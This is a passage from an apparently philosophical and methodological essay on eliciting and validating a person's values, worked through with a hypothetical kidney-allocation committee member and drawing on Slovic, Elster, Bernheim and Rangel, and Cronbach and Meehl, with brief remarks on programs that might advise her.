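The psychologist Paul Slovic takes another view. He thinks that when people are asked what they prefer, they often have no stored answer, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrate this view with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, who represents Slovic's view, says they are nothing until he calls them.

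Many economists accept that people's answers depend on wording and context but think a consistent set of preferences lies underneath. If so, researchers should be able to recover those preferences by correcting for people's mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this strategy treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

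Their point applies to some of the remedies for framing effects. Calling one of Ana's conflicting answers a mistake assumes that sound reasoning would lead her to the other. But if each wording brings out a real reason, as Bermúdez argues, she could correct every error of fact and logic and still have both answers.

The construction view is implausible as an account of everything people value. Ana doesn't need to work out on the spot whether hospitals should auction kidneys, and people in the kidney studies almost never reversed their choices on easy pairs. Slovic's defenders can answer that construction is a matter of degree and is most likely when the options are unfamiliar and the considerations conflict, a description that fits Ana's close calls fairly well.

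### Values a person is still learning

Someone who takes a music appreciation class may want to love classical music before she can say what is good about it. She needs the class because she doesn't yet hear what there is to hear, and she would miss the point of it if she only wanted the grade. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people like her, who are working towards a value they only partly understand.

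L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences, such as having a first child, that change both what people know and what they want. A person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for her, and she can't rely only on her present preferences, because the experience may replace them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew suggests that people in this situation should give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Ana now treats a year of life as worth 1.5 years of waiting, but expects to treat it as worth only 0.8 after a year of working on a dialysis ward. One patient would gain four more years than another but has waited four fewer. In years of waiting, that patient's advantage is

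4 × 1.5 − 4 = 2

by her present values, and

4 × 0.8 − 4 = −0.8

by her future ones. If she counts both selves equally, the average is 0.6 and she should choose the patient with more to gain. If she gives her future self three quarters of the weight, it is −0.1 and she should choose the other. This assumes that a year of waiting means the same to both selves, and it is hard to see what would settle the weights.

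One objection is that these people already have ordinary present values. The music student wants to love classical music, which looks like one of Frankfurt's desires about desires. Callard answers that the student does not yet grasp what she is trying to love, so getting a clearer idea of it is part of learning to love it. A more practical worry is that researchers could explain away any inconsistency by saying that the person is still learning. They should be able to check that explanation, because a learner's changes should have a direction and she should generally be able to say what she missed before.

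### What passing each test is worth

The table shows how much a pass is worth on each account, if the result isn't due to chance.

| Test | Patterns of choice | Informed wants | Identification and plans | Construction | Values being learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability on repetition | Evidence | Irrelevant | Weak evidence | Misleads if the same cues return | Irrelevant |
| Consistency under reframing | Evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Evidence | Irrelevant |
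| Agreement between methods | Irrelevant unless both methods involve choices | Irrelevant if she lacks the same facts each time | Evidence | Evidence if the methods give different cues | Weak evidence |
| Persistence after counterarguments | Irrelevant | Evidence | Evidence | Misleads if defending an answer creates the conviction | Misleads if she is refusing to learn |
| Prediction of later choices | Evidence | Misleads if her ignorance persists | Misleads if habit or weakness decides | Misleads if every choice has the same format | Misleads if she is about to change |

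*Stability on repetition* assumes that a value lasts from one session to the next. A disposition to choose has to last at least a little while, and a policy that lasted less than a fortnight would do little to organise a person's life. But people can hold uninformed wants for decades, so stability is weak evidence of what Ana would want if she knew more. On the construction view, a retest with the same screen and the same three facts may only show that the same materials produce the same answer. If a person is still learning a value, her answers may stay the same for a few weeks because she is making no progress.

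*Consistency under reframing* assumes that people value what is at stake, whatever the wording. This fits an account based on choice as long as both wordings leave Ana with the same beliefs about her options. Passing is especially useful on the construction view, because it rules out one cue she might have built her answer from. It is only weak evidence about her informed wants, since she could be wrong about dialysis under both wordings. Failing is stronger evidence, because her two answers can't both be what she would want if she fully understood the case. A learner may be consistent because her grasp of the subject is crude, like a beginner who ranks symphonies by length.

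*Agreement between methods* assumes that a single value guides both what a person says and what she chooses. A strict believer in revealed preference would use an interview only if it helped to predict choices. On an account based on identification, a match between Ana's choices and her stated plans is good evidence, because it suggests that she isn't acting against the values she identifies with. If people construct their answers when asked, agreement across methods that draw their attention to different things would be somewhat surprising. Someone who is still learning to value something often says she values it before she chooses accordingly, so a match is weak evidence that she has learned to value it.

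*Persistence after counterarguments* assumes that a person's real values would survive hearing the relevant considerations. This is close to defining values as what a person would want if fully informed, although the test provides only a few pages of argument. But if Ana's values are patterns in her choices, what she chose before reading an objection already showed what she preferred at the time. The test can also create the conviction it is meant to detect, because Ana may talk herself into a half-formed answer while defending it and then keep believing it.

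*Prediction of later choices* assumes that a person's values show in what she goes on to do. This holds without further conditions only on the account based on choice. On the other accounts, a correct forecast may not reflect Ana's values, because it may succeed only because she never learns the relevant facts, gives in to the same temptation each time, or sees the patients presented in the same format in every file. Behaviour still matters on those accounts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, remarks that we would disbelieve someone who claimed to value honesty but never showed the slightest urge to be honest when it was easy.

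### A smoker and Huckleberry Finn

A man who has smoked a pack a day for ten years may say he wants to quit, but a forecast that he will smoke tomorrow is almost certain to be right. This is a standard case of weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best to do. Anyone who equates his values with his choices seems forced to say that he values smoking more than quitting and does not mean what he says about wanting to quit.

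But the same man may also pay £200 for a course to help him stop, or ask his wife to hide his cigarettes. These choices suggest that he prefers not to smoke, so a program trained only on what he does when someone offers him a cigarette has an incomplete record even of his behaviour. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew a person's beliefs, because choosing also depends on efficacy, which for the smoker presumably means his ability to carry out a decision.

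In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith allows that tiredness, illness or despair can break the link between judging that something is good and being moved to do it. He argues that a person who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is being irrational. The smoker's judgement can therefore be sincere even though he keeps smoking. Railton's remark suggests checking what the smoker does when not smoking is easy. If he wants to quit, he should at least sometimes be glad of an excuse not to smoke, such as when his cigarettes are in the car and it is raining.

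Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, shows much the same pattern. He helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this wrongs Jim's owner. He sets out to report Jim, but when two men ask about his companion, he lies to protect Jim and then feels guilty. A questionnaire would record that Huck thinks people should return runaway slaves. He would endorse that summary of his values, but it would fail to predict what he does. A program with data on how he befriended Jim on the river might predict his actions much better.

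Both the smoker and Huck act predictably against what they say. Most readers think the smoker's values show in his words, but Huck's show in his actions. Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) defends this reading of Huck, arguing that he responds to Jim's humanity even though he couldn't state it as a reason. Smith distinguishes recognising a rule, as people do with rules of etiquette, from embracing it. Huck recognises what his society requires, but his guilt suggests that he has partly embraced it too.

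An account based on choice is right about Huck's values but wrong about the smoker's. Watson's account has the opposite result, because Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in. Frankfurt's may fit Huck better, because Huck eventually tears up a letter to Jim's owner and resolves to go to hell for it. He seems committed to helping Jim while still believing it is wrong.

Tests of stability and prediction can't separate the two cases, but presenting each person with arguments against what he says he values might. The smoker has heard the reasons to keep smoking and still says he wants to stop. Huck has hardly heard a serious argument against slavery, and his stated principle might not survive one. If he gave it up but stayed loyal to Jim, that would support the view that loyalty was his deeper value. But if he heard arguments only from the people he grew up with, the test would strengthen the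 wrong principle.

### A convert and a patient who has stopped hoping

Suppose a man who has always supported long prison sentences teaches in a prison for two years and changes his mind. He gives good reasons, such as not having known how many prisoners entered as teenagers. The value elicited from him before he took the job would fail a retest and predict his later votes poorly, even though it may have been an accurate description at the time.

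If values are informed wants, his new view has a better claim to be what he valued all along, since he now knows more. But the job also changed him. Two years with victims of crime would have taught him other true things, and might have changed his view in the opposite direction. It would help to know whether he can still explain what seemed right about his old view, and whether the facts that persuaded him also persuade people who have never been inside a prison. If nothing but the experience could have changed his mind, his case is closer to the ones Paul describes, and there may be no fact about which of his two views was really his. The researchers should at least record when they elicited the value.

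The opposite problem arises when values stay the same for a bad reason. A patient learns that she can't have a transplant because of a heart condition. Five years later, she says she wouldn't want one anyway, because surgery is dangerous and she has grown used to dialysis. She says this every time researchers ask, however they word the question, and she has an answer to every objection. A forecast that she won't seek a transplant will come true, if only because nobody offers her one.

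Jon Elster calls such cases adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The preference changes without the person noticing, usually because the unavailable option comes to seem worse. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to like what one has. On an account based on identification, a woman who chose to make the best of dialysis would have a much stronger claim that her preference is her own than one whose hopes had faded without her noticing.

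She could pass all five tests, because none of them changes what is available to her. Elster suggests looking at what happens when the option opens up. If she is free to accept or refuse a transplant and still doesn't want one, necessity can't be what sustains her preference. If her interest returns as soon as her heart condition improves, her earlier preference probably depended on the lack of an alternative. Nobody should lie to her about her chances of a transplant in order to run this test, so researchers may have to wait for a real change. They should also be careful about dismissing her view, because after five years she knows more about living on dialysis than most of the healthy people who think she must be deceiving herself.

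### When there is no settled value to find

If Ana fails a test, the measure may have been poor, or she may have no settled value on the question. Several accounts allow for the second possibility. On the construction view, we should expect it in close calls, and someone who is still learning may settle on a view later. Finding that she has no settled value would also be useful, provided the researchers can show that bad data doesn't explain the result.

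Researchers can first check whether the failure is confined to one trade-off. If Ana answers steadily when a pair of patients sets age against waiting time but not when it sets years gained against waiting time, carelessness and a badly designed screen are poor explanations, because they should have affected both. Researchers can then check whether her choices, her division of points and her interview all become unsteady over the same patients, since a flaw in one measure should mostly affect only that measure's results.

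Better measurement should also help if the problem is random error. If she has a settled view about a pair and gives it 80% of the time, two single answers will agree only 68% of the time. But if the researchers ask nine times in each of two sessions, disguising the repeats, the majority answers from the two sessions will agree about 96% of the time. If she has no leaning at all, the majorities will agree only half the time, however often the researchers ask. A faint leaning is hard to tell from none, because if she favours one patient 55% of the time, the majorities from nine answers per session will agree only about 53% of the time.

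If Ana's answers split evenly, she might consider the patients exactly equal, or she might have no settled way of comparing them. Philosophers distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option. Here, the researchers give one patient an extra year of life, which should break the tie if the two claims were exactly equal. If Ana still divides her answers about evenly, she probably didn't consider the claims equal. The researchers should first confirm that she notices the extra year by showing her two patients who are otherwise identical. If she reliably picks the one with the extra year there, but it makes no difference when one patient has also waited much longer, her difficulty is in comparing years gained with years waited.

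If her answers change predictably with the wording, the measure is detecting a real response to the description rather than a settled view of the patients.

The researchers can also let her say that she has no view. This is still self-report, and some people will say it to avoid a hard question, while others will make up a confident answer. Her claim to have no view is more believable if she makes it about the same pairs on which her repeated answers differ. The researchers can then report that she has a settled view when the difference in years gained is large, but not when it is small. If she later has to vote on one of the unsettled cases, she may be forming a view on it for the first time.

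## Combining the tests when they agree and when they conflict

Suppose Ana's principle passes four of the five tests and fails the other. The researchers can't just count passes to decide whether to keep it, because several of the results may have the same cause.

### Results that share a cause

Ben, another hypothetical volunteer, repeats only 65% of his choices on the retest. By the same calculation as for Ana, he gives his settled view about 77% of the time, so even a fully correct principle would predict only about 77% of his new choices. If a second method matches his settled view 80% of the time, it will agree with his choices on about 66% of pairs. He will also reverse himself on 35% of reworded pairs even if the wording makes no difference to him. Researchers who wanted 80% on every test would record four failures, all caused by the noise in Ben's answers.

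The retest can prevent this double counting because it shows how high the other scores could go. The attenuation formula gives this ceiling for correlations between methods, and prediction has a similar one. Judged against these ceilings, Ben has failed only the retest. But the noise also makes the other tests less informative about him. A principle that matched only 80% of his settled views would predict his choices 11 percentage points less accurately than the right one, compared with 17 points for Ana.

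Passes can share a cause too. If Ana follows a crude rule, or if one language model interpreted both her choices and her interview, several passes may provide little more evidence than one.

### Requiring, averaging and weighing

The strictest rule keeps a principle only if it passes all five tests. If a correct principle passes each test 80% of the time, independently of the others, this rule keeps only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of correct principles. If a wrong principle passes each test half the time, also independently, the rule keeps about 3% of wrong ones. Requiring only four passes would keep 74% of correct principles, but also 19% of wrong ones.

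Averaging the scores lets high scores offset a low one, which can hide a decisive failure. Suppose Ana scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 on four tests. The researchers then show her 20 pairs in which the older patient would gain more years. Only these pairs can distinguish concern for years gained from a preference for youth, and she chooses the older patient in just five of them, a score of 0.25. Her average is still a respectable 0.77. The average also mixes different scales. A score of 0.5 is chance level when Ana chooses between two patients, but it would be a fairly strong correlation between two methods.

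Bayesian weighting deals with both problems. For each result, the researchers estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a correct principle would produce that result than a wrong one would. They then multiply:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × LR₄ × LR₅.

Suppose passes on the five tests, in their usual order, have ratios of 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 2. The product is 10.8, so five passes would raise even odds to a probability of 10.8 / 11.8, or about 92%. Now suppose Ana passes the first four tests but fails the last one badly, with a score that a correct principle would produce 1% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. The ratio for that result is 1/50, and the final probability is about 10%.

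Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent once we know whether the principle is correct. If nearly everyone who passes the retest also passes the reframing test, whether or not the principle is correct, the second pass adds almost no evidence. The researchers should then keep only the ratio of 2 for these two tests, which reduces the product to 7.2 and the probability to about 0.88. If the second pass adds a little evidence, with a ratio of 1.2, the probability is about 0.90.

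If the stated principle, that Ana cares about years gained, is wrong, she may favour the young or have no settled view. Suppose all three possibilities start out equally likely. Someone who follows either principle passes each test 80% of the time, and someone with no settled view passes 40% of the time. Five independent passes reduce the probability that she has no settled view from 33% to under 2%. But the probability that she cares about years gained rises only to 49%, because someone who favours the young is just as likely to pass. More passes on such tests could not raise it above 50%.

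The researchers could separate the two principles by testing pairs in which the older patient would gain more. Suppose someone who cares about years gained passes this test 80% of the time, someone who favours the young 5%, and someone with no settled view 40%. One pass would then raise the probability that the person cares about years gained to about 93%, and would be more useful than another five retests.

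These ratios are all invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for elicited values. Researchers could estimate them roughly by checking how often other volunteers' principles pass Ana's tests. But the program's real mistakes will often be near misses, such as confusing youth with years gained, which are harder to catch than a stranger's principle.

### Three checks on the same choices

The most thorough recent comparison of such checks comes from economics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It defines a choice as improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would have chosen differently. The term covers more than mistakes, because a busy person may sensibly take a shortcut and still make a choice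 that a faster thinker could improve.

In a typical task, people chose between $14 for sure and a 50% chance of $30. The sure amount was always a dollar more or a dollar less than the gamble's average payoff, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would have taken it half the time. In the main experiment, people took it about three quarters of the time. Bernheim and colleagues tried in three ways to find out whether this caution was a real preference or a flaw in how people chose.

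- *Checking understanding* means asking people to fill in a table with the chances and payments for each option, and setting aside the choices of those who get it wrong.
- *Asking about confidence* means having people rate each choice from 0 to 100 and treating low ratings as a sign of a flaw.
- *Matching patterns* means giving people a similar task with a right answer. Here, they chose between a plain sum and a sum they had to calculate, such as half of $30, with no risk involved. If the same pattern appears in this task, the method treats it as a flaw in the original choices too.

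| Method | How often people took the sure or plain amount | What the method implies about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% with correct tables, 67% with incorrect ones | It is not due to misunderstanding |
| Asking about confidence | 43% when confidence was below 50, 78% otherwise | Its absence is the flaw |
| Matching patterns | 64% in the riskless task, where it was better half the time | It is a flaw |

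The methods therefore gave different results for which choices to discard and what people would prefer without the flawed ones. They differed in the same way on another well-known pattern, the common ratio effect, in which people become less cautious when the chance of winning each prize shrinks by the same factor.

A majority vote would have favoured caution by two to one, but Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three methods. Checking understanding missed about a quarter of the errors in the riskless task, where they could identify errors objectively. Matching patterns worked partly because some people mistook the riskless task for a gamble. Those whose tables showed this confusion took the plain amount 71% of the time in the simplest version of the task, compared with 53% for everyone else. In another experiment, clearer instructions and reminders that no risk was involved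 almost eliminated the apparent caution.

Confidence is itself a self-report, and it measured something other than the quality of the choice. Bernheim and colleagues had 600 new people rate possible reasons for their lack of complete confidence. For risky choices, a suspicion that they had chosen badly, for example by misunderstanding the options, was among the top-rated reasons in only 22% of cases. A reason that implied no such suspicion, such as a near tie or the chance of an unlucky outcome, was among them in 87% of cases. (Ties for first place count in both figures.) With a more precise question from another research team, the figures were 38% and 81%. These explanations are self-reports too, but Bernheim and colleagues point out that anyone who distrusts them still can't rule out the reasons that don't imply a bad choice, so distrusting them doesn't justify relying on confidence. If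 Ana says she is unsure about a pair, she may only mean that both patients have a strong claim.

The experiments used small gambles and paid online volunteers, so the error rates may not apply to decisions about kidneys. Ana's choices also have no riskless version with a right answer. But Bernheim and colleagues' distinction between excluding a choice and trusting it still applies. Failing a check is a reason to exclude a choice as a guide to what the person wants, but a choice that passes may have other flaws. A check that misses many bad choices can still be useful because other checks may catch them, but no later check can restore a good choice that was wrongly discarded. If five independent checks each wrongly discarded 10% of Ana's sound judgements, together they would discard 41%.

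### Ranking only what never conflicts

An older proposal, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), ranks options without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices is right. Bernheim and Rangel first separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect a choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Option x then ranks above option y only if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions and whatever else is on offer.

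In the earlier example, Ana's exchange rate was 1.5 years of waiting for each year of life under one wording and 2.5 under the other. Suppose one patient would gain four more years of life than another but has waited less. Those four years are worth six years of waiting under the first wording and ten under the second. If the difference in waiting time is less than six years, Ana chooses the patient with more to gain under either wording. If it is more than ten, she chooses the one who has waited longer under either wording. Between six and ten years, the rule leaves the two patients unranked.

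The ranking cannot be circular. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, Ana could not choose anyone when all three were available, because each would rank below one of the others. This argument assumes that she would choose someone from any group of patients, including a group of three. Ana has only ever seen two patients at a time, so the researchers would have to show her some groups of three before relying on this argument. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules the person's choices leaves at least as much unranked.

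The drawback is that the ranking can become very incomplete, because each new ancillary condition can create conflicts but never remove them. If Ana's exchange rate fell to 0.8 after she read an objection, and the researchers counted her answers before and after it equally, the undecided range would stretch from just over three years to ten. Requiring that there be no contrary answers is also too strict when answers are noisy. If Ana gives her settled view 92% of the time, she gives it all ten times on only about 43% of pairs, so slips alone would leave more than half of the pairs unranked. A more practical version would ignore as many contrary answers as random slips could explain.

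Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to narrow the undecided range by removing choices that are poor guides, for example because the person misread the options. They are sceptical about asking the person which of two conflicting choices to follow. The answer would be another choice made under its own conditions, and it might conflict with a further choice about how to make such choices, with no natural place to stop. If Ana decides on Monday that her calm judgements should overrule her hurried ones, she makes that decision while calm, so it isn't neutral between the two.

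### Looking for a pattern that makes sense

None of these rules specifies what results to expect if the principle is right. Psychologists approach this through construct validation. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect their test results to reflect. They recommend construct validation when no available standard for the attribute is fully adequate, as is the case with values.

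Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which suggests that the test doesn't measure ambition. Researchers can be fairly confident that it measures anxiety if a theory of anxiety explains the correlations they found and doesn't predict any that they looked for and didn't find.

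For Ana's principle, a similar pattern would include some choices that the scores fail to predict. If volunteers' scores for concern about years gained measure that concern, they should predict choices between patients of the same age, but not choices between a younger and an older patient who would gain the same number of years. If the scores also predicted the second kind of choice, that would suggest they partly measure concern for youth.

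When two measures that should agree don't, the other tests can help show why. If Ana's choices are stable but her interview answers change from week to week, the problem is more likely to be in the interview. If both are stable, and her choices predict new choices while her interview answers predict new interview answers, the researchers should report two principles and say where each applies.

Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. People accepted thermometers partly because the readings matched what felt hot. But thermometers turned out to be more consistent than touch and more regularly related to things like gas pressure, so people now trust them over touch. Endorsement might lose its place as a standard in the same way. The comparison is limited, though, because Ana may have some authority over what she values,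 which people never had over temperature.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane later recast validation as an argument for a particular interpretation and use of a score. Researchers lay out each step from the answers to the decision they want to make, then look for evidence at the weakest step. In Ana's case, the steps go from her 60 answers to an exchange rate, then to the choices she would make on other pairs, then to how she would judge real patients, and finally to letting a program advise the committee. The retest and the reworded pairs support the step to other pairs, and sealed forecasts of real votes support the step to real patients. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that the program should advise anyone. A principle may be good enough to start a conversation with Ana but far too weak to use in place of her vote when she is absent.

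Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) object in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* that in practice researchers use statistics to avoid asking what they are measuring. They focus on questionnaires about well-being. One popular mood questionnaire asks whether people feel alert or attentive but omits joy and sadness, because its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to shorten it. Different measures can also pass the usual checks while supporting different conclusions about well-being. Ratings of life as a whole correlate more with income, whereas reports of feelings correlate more with things like respect and having friends to count on. Both sets of correlations look plausible, so choosing between the measures requires a view about what well-being is.

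*Is Well-being a Number?*, a blog post on the same problem, adds that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, which hides the value judgements involved. The same could happen with Ana. A habit of always favouring one kind of patient could produce strong correlations, and researchers might call it a value only because their program was built to output values.

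Defenders of construct validation can reply that this is a criticism of careless practice. Alexandrova and Haybron themselves accept that the method is sound in theory. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network of expected relationships. Cronbach and Meehl clearly meant theory to matter, since the anxiety test deserves its name only if a theory of anxiety can explain the results.

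The reply is fair, but better statistics would not be enough, because someone still has to say what the value should be related to. People who think values are patterns of choice will expect different relationships from people who think values are what a person would want if she were fully informed. Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess normative validity, meaning whether a measure respects what is important about the thing measured. They admit that philosophers disagree about this, so they ask for at least a brief discussion in every validation paper. For elicited values, researchers could state before the tests which account of values they are using, since how much each passed test counts depends on that account.

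### Reporting a profile

A single score would hide most of this, so it is better to report each result beside the figure needed to interpret it. The table shows Ana's results from the earlier examples and adds an invented one, in which she usually chose the older patient on the pairs that separate youth from years gained.

| Check | Ana's result | Comparison | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs again | Same patient in 17 of 20 | 10 by chance | Fairly stable |
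| New wording | Reversed 7 of 20 | Reversed 3 of 20 with the old wording | Wording may matter on close calls |
| Waiting-time questions | Agreed with her choices on 13 of 20 | About 15 if random error were the only problem | No clear conflict |
| Objection about older patients | 7 changes on pairs where the patient with more to gain was younger | 1 change on the other 40 pairs | She probably gives the objection some weight |
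| New pairs | Principle right on 30 of 40 | Majority answer right on 28, perfect predictor on about 37 | Little evidence that it beats the majority |
| Older patient would gain more | Chose the older patient in 15 of 20 | 10 by chance | Favours years gained over youth |

This profile gives reasonable support for the claim that Ana cares about years gained but rather weak support for the claim that the program has detected anything unusual about her, a difference that averaging the test results would hide.

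The researchers should report where the principle applies as well as how well it did. When one patient would gain four more years, they could write that Ana favours that patient if the other has waited up to six years longer, and favours the other if the difference is more than ten years. Between six and ten, they should write "undecided" and give the reason. The reason matters because more questions are needed if the researchers asked about only two such pairs, but not if Ana's answer depends on the wording. A program that uses the principle should receive these entries too, so that it refers undecided cases to a person instead of applying an average exchange rate.

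The report should also include the date of each session, how many answers the researchers discarded and why, and who wrote the counterarguments. If several tests used the same language model, readers need to know that before they treat the results as independent.

### Where the person's judgement returns

The calculation can still include Ana's agreement, weighted by how much evidence it provides. If people accept correct descriptions 95% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time, as supposed at the start, her yes has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Added to five passes, it would raise the probability from 0.92 to about 0.94. The researchers could make her verdict more informative by showing her two unlabelled principles, one about years gained and one about youth, and asking which describes her better. She could then no longer simply agree with whatever she read.

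But the five tests also depend on her judgement in ways that no likelihood ratio captures. One such judgement is which descriptions are equivalent. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still be there if somebody else made the choice. A car would still be red, but the time at which Ana chooses is a fact about her choosing. By this standard, the wording of a file is probably an ancillary condition, because it makes no difference to the patient who receives the kidney. But they accept that people may draw the line differently, and if Ana thinks being deprived of years is a wrong in itself, she may reject the whole comparison between "gained" and "lost".

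She should also have some say in which arguments are fair. It seems safer to let her limit the methods of persuasion than to let her veto whole viewpoints, since a veto could protect her principle from its best critics. She might rule out false claims, attempts to shame her and speakers who earn a bonus for changing her mind, while the researchers make sure she hears from supporters of each main view. If she later gives up her principle, she will have done so under conditions she accepted.

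Her judgement matters most when results conflict and no further measurement would help. Suppose she sees that changing the wording moves her exchange rate from 1.5 to 2.5 and decides that 2 is right, much as Benjamin and colleagues' students revised some of their conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel's objection still applies, because this decision is one more choice and can't prove that 2 was her real rate all along. But it can settle what she wants a program to use from now on. The researchers should record it as a dated decision and keep the original range beside it.

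These rulings differ from an answer of "sounds right" because Ana makes them about the procedure, where possible before she knows which result they will favour, and because they commit her to something. She can still be careless or easily influenced, so the researchers can ask her the same questions again a few weeks later, with the order reversed, and see whether her rulings change. They could test those answers too, so someone has to decide when to stop. One repetition may be enough for a program that only suggests questions to a committee, but a program that votes for her would need more.
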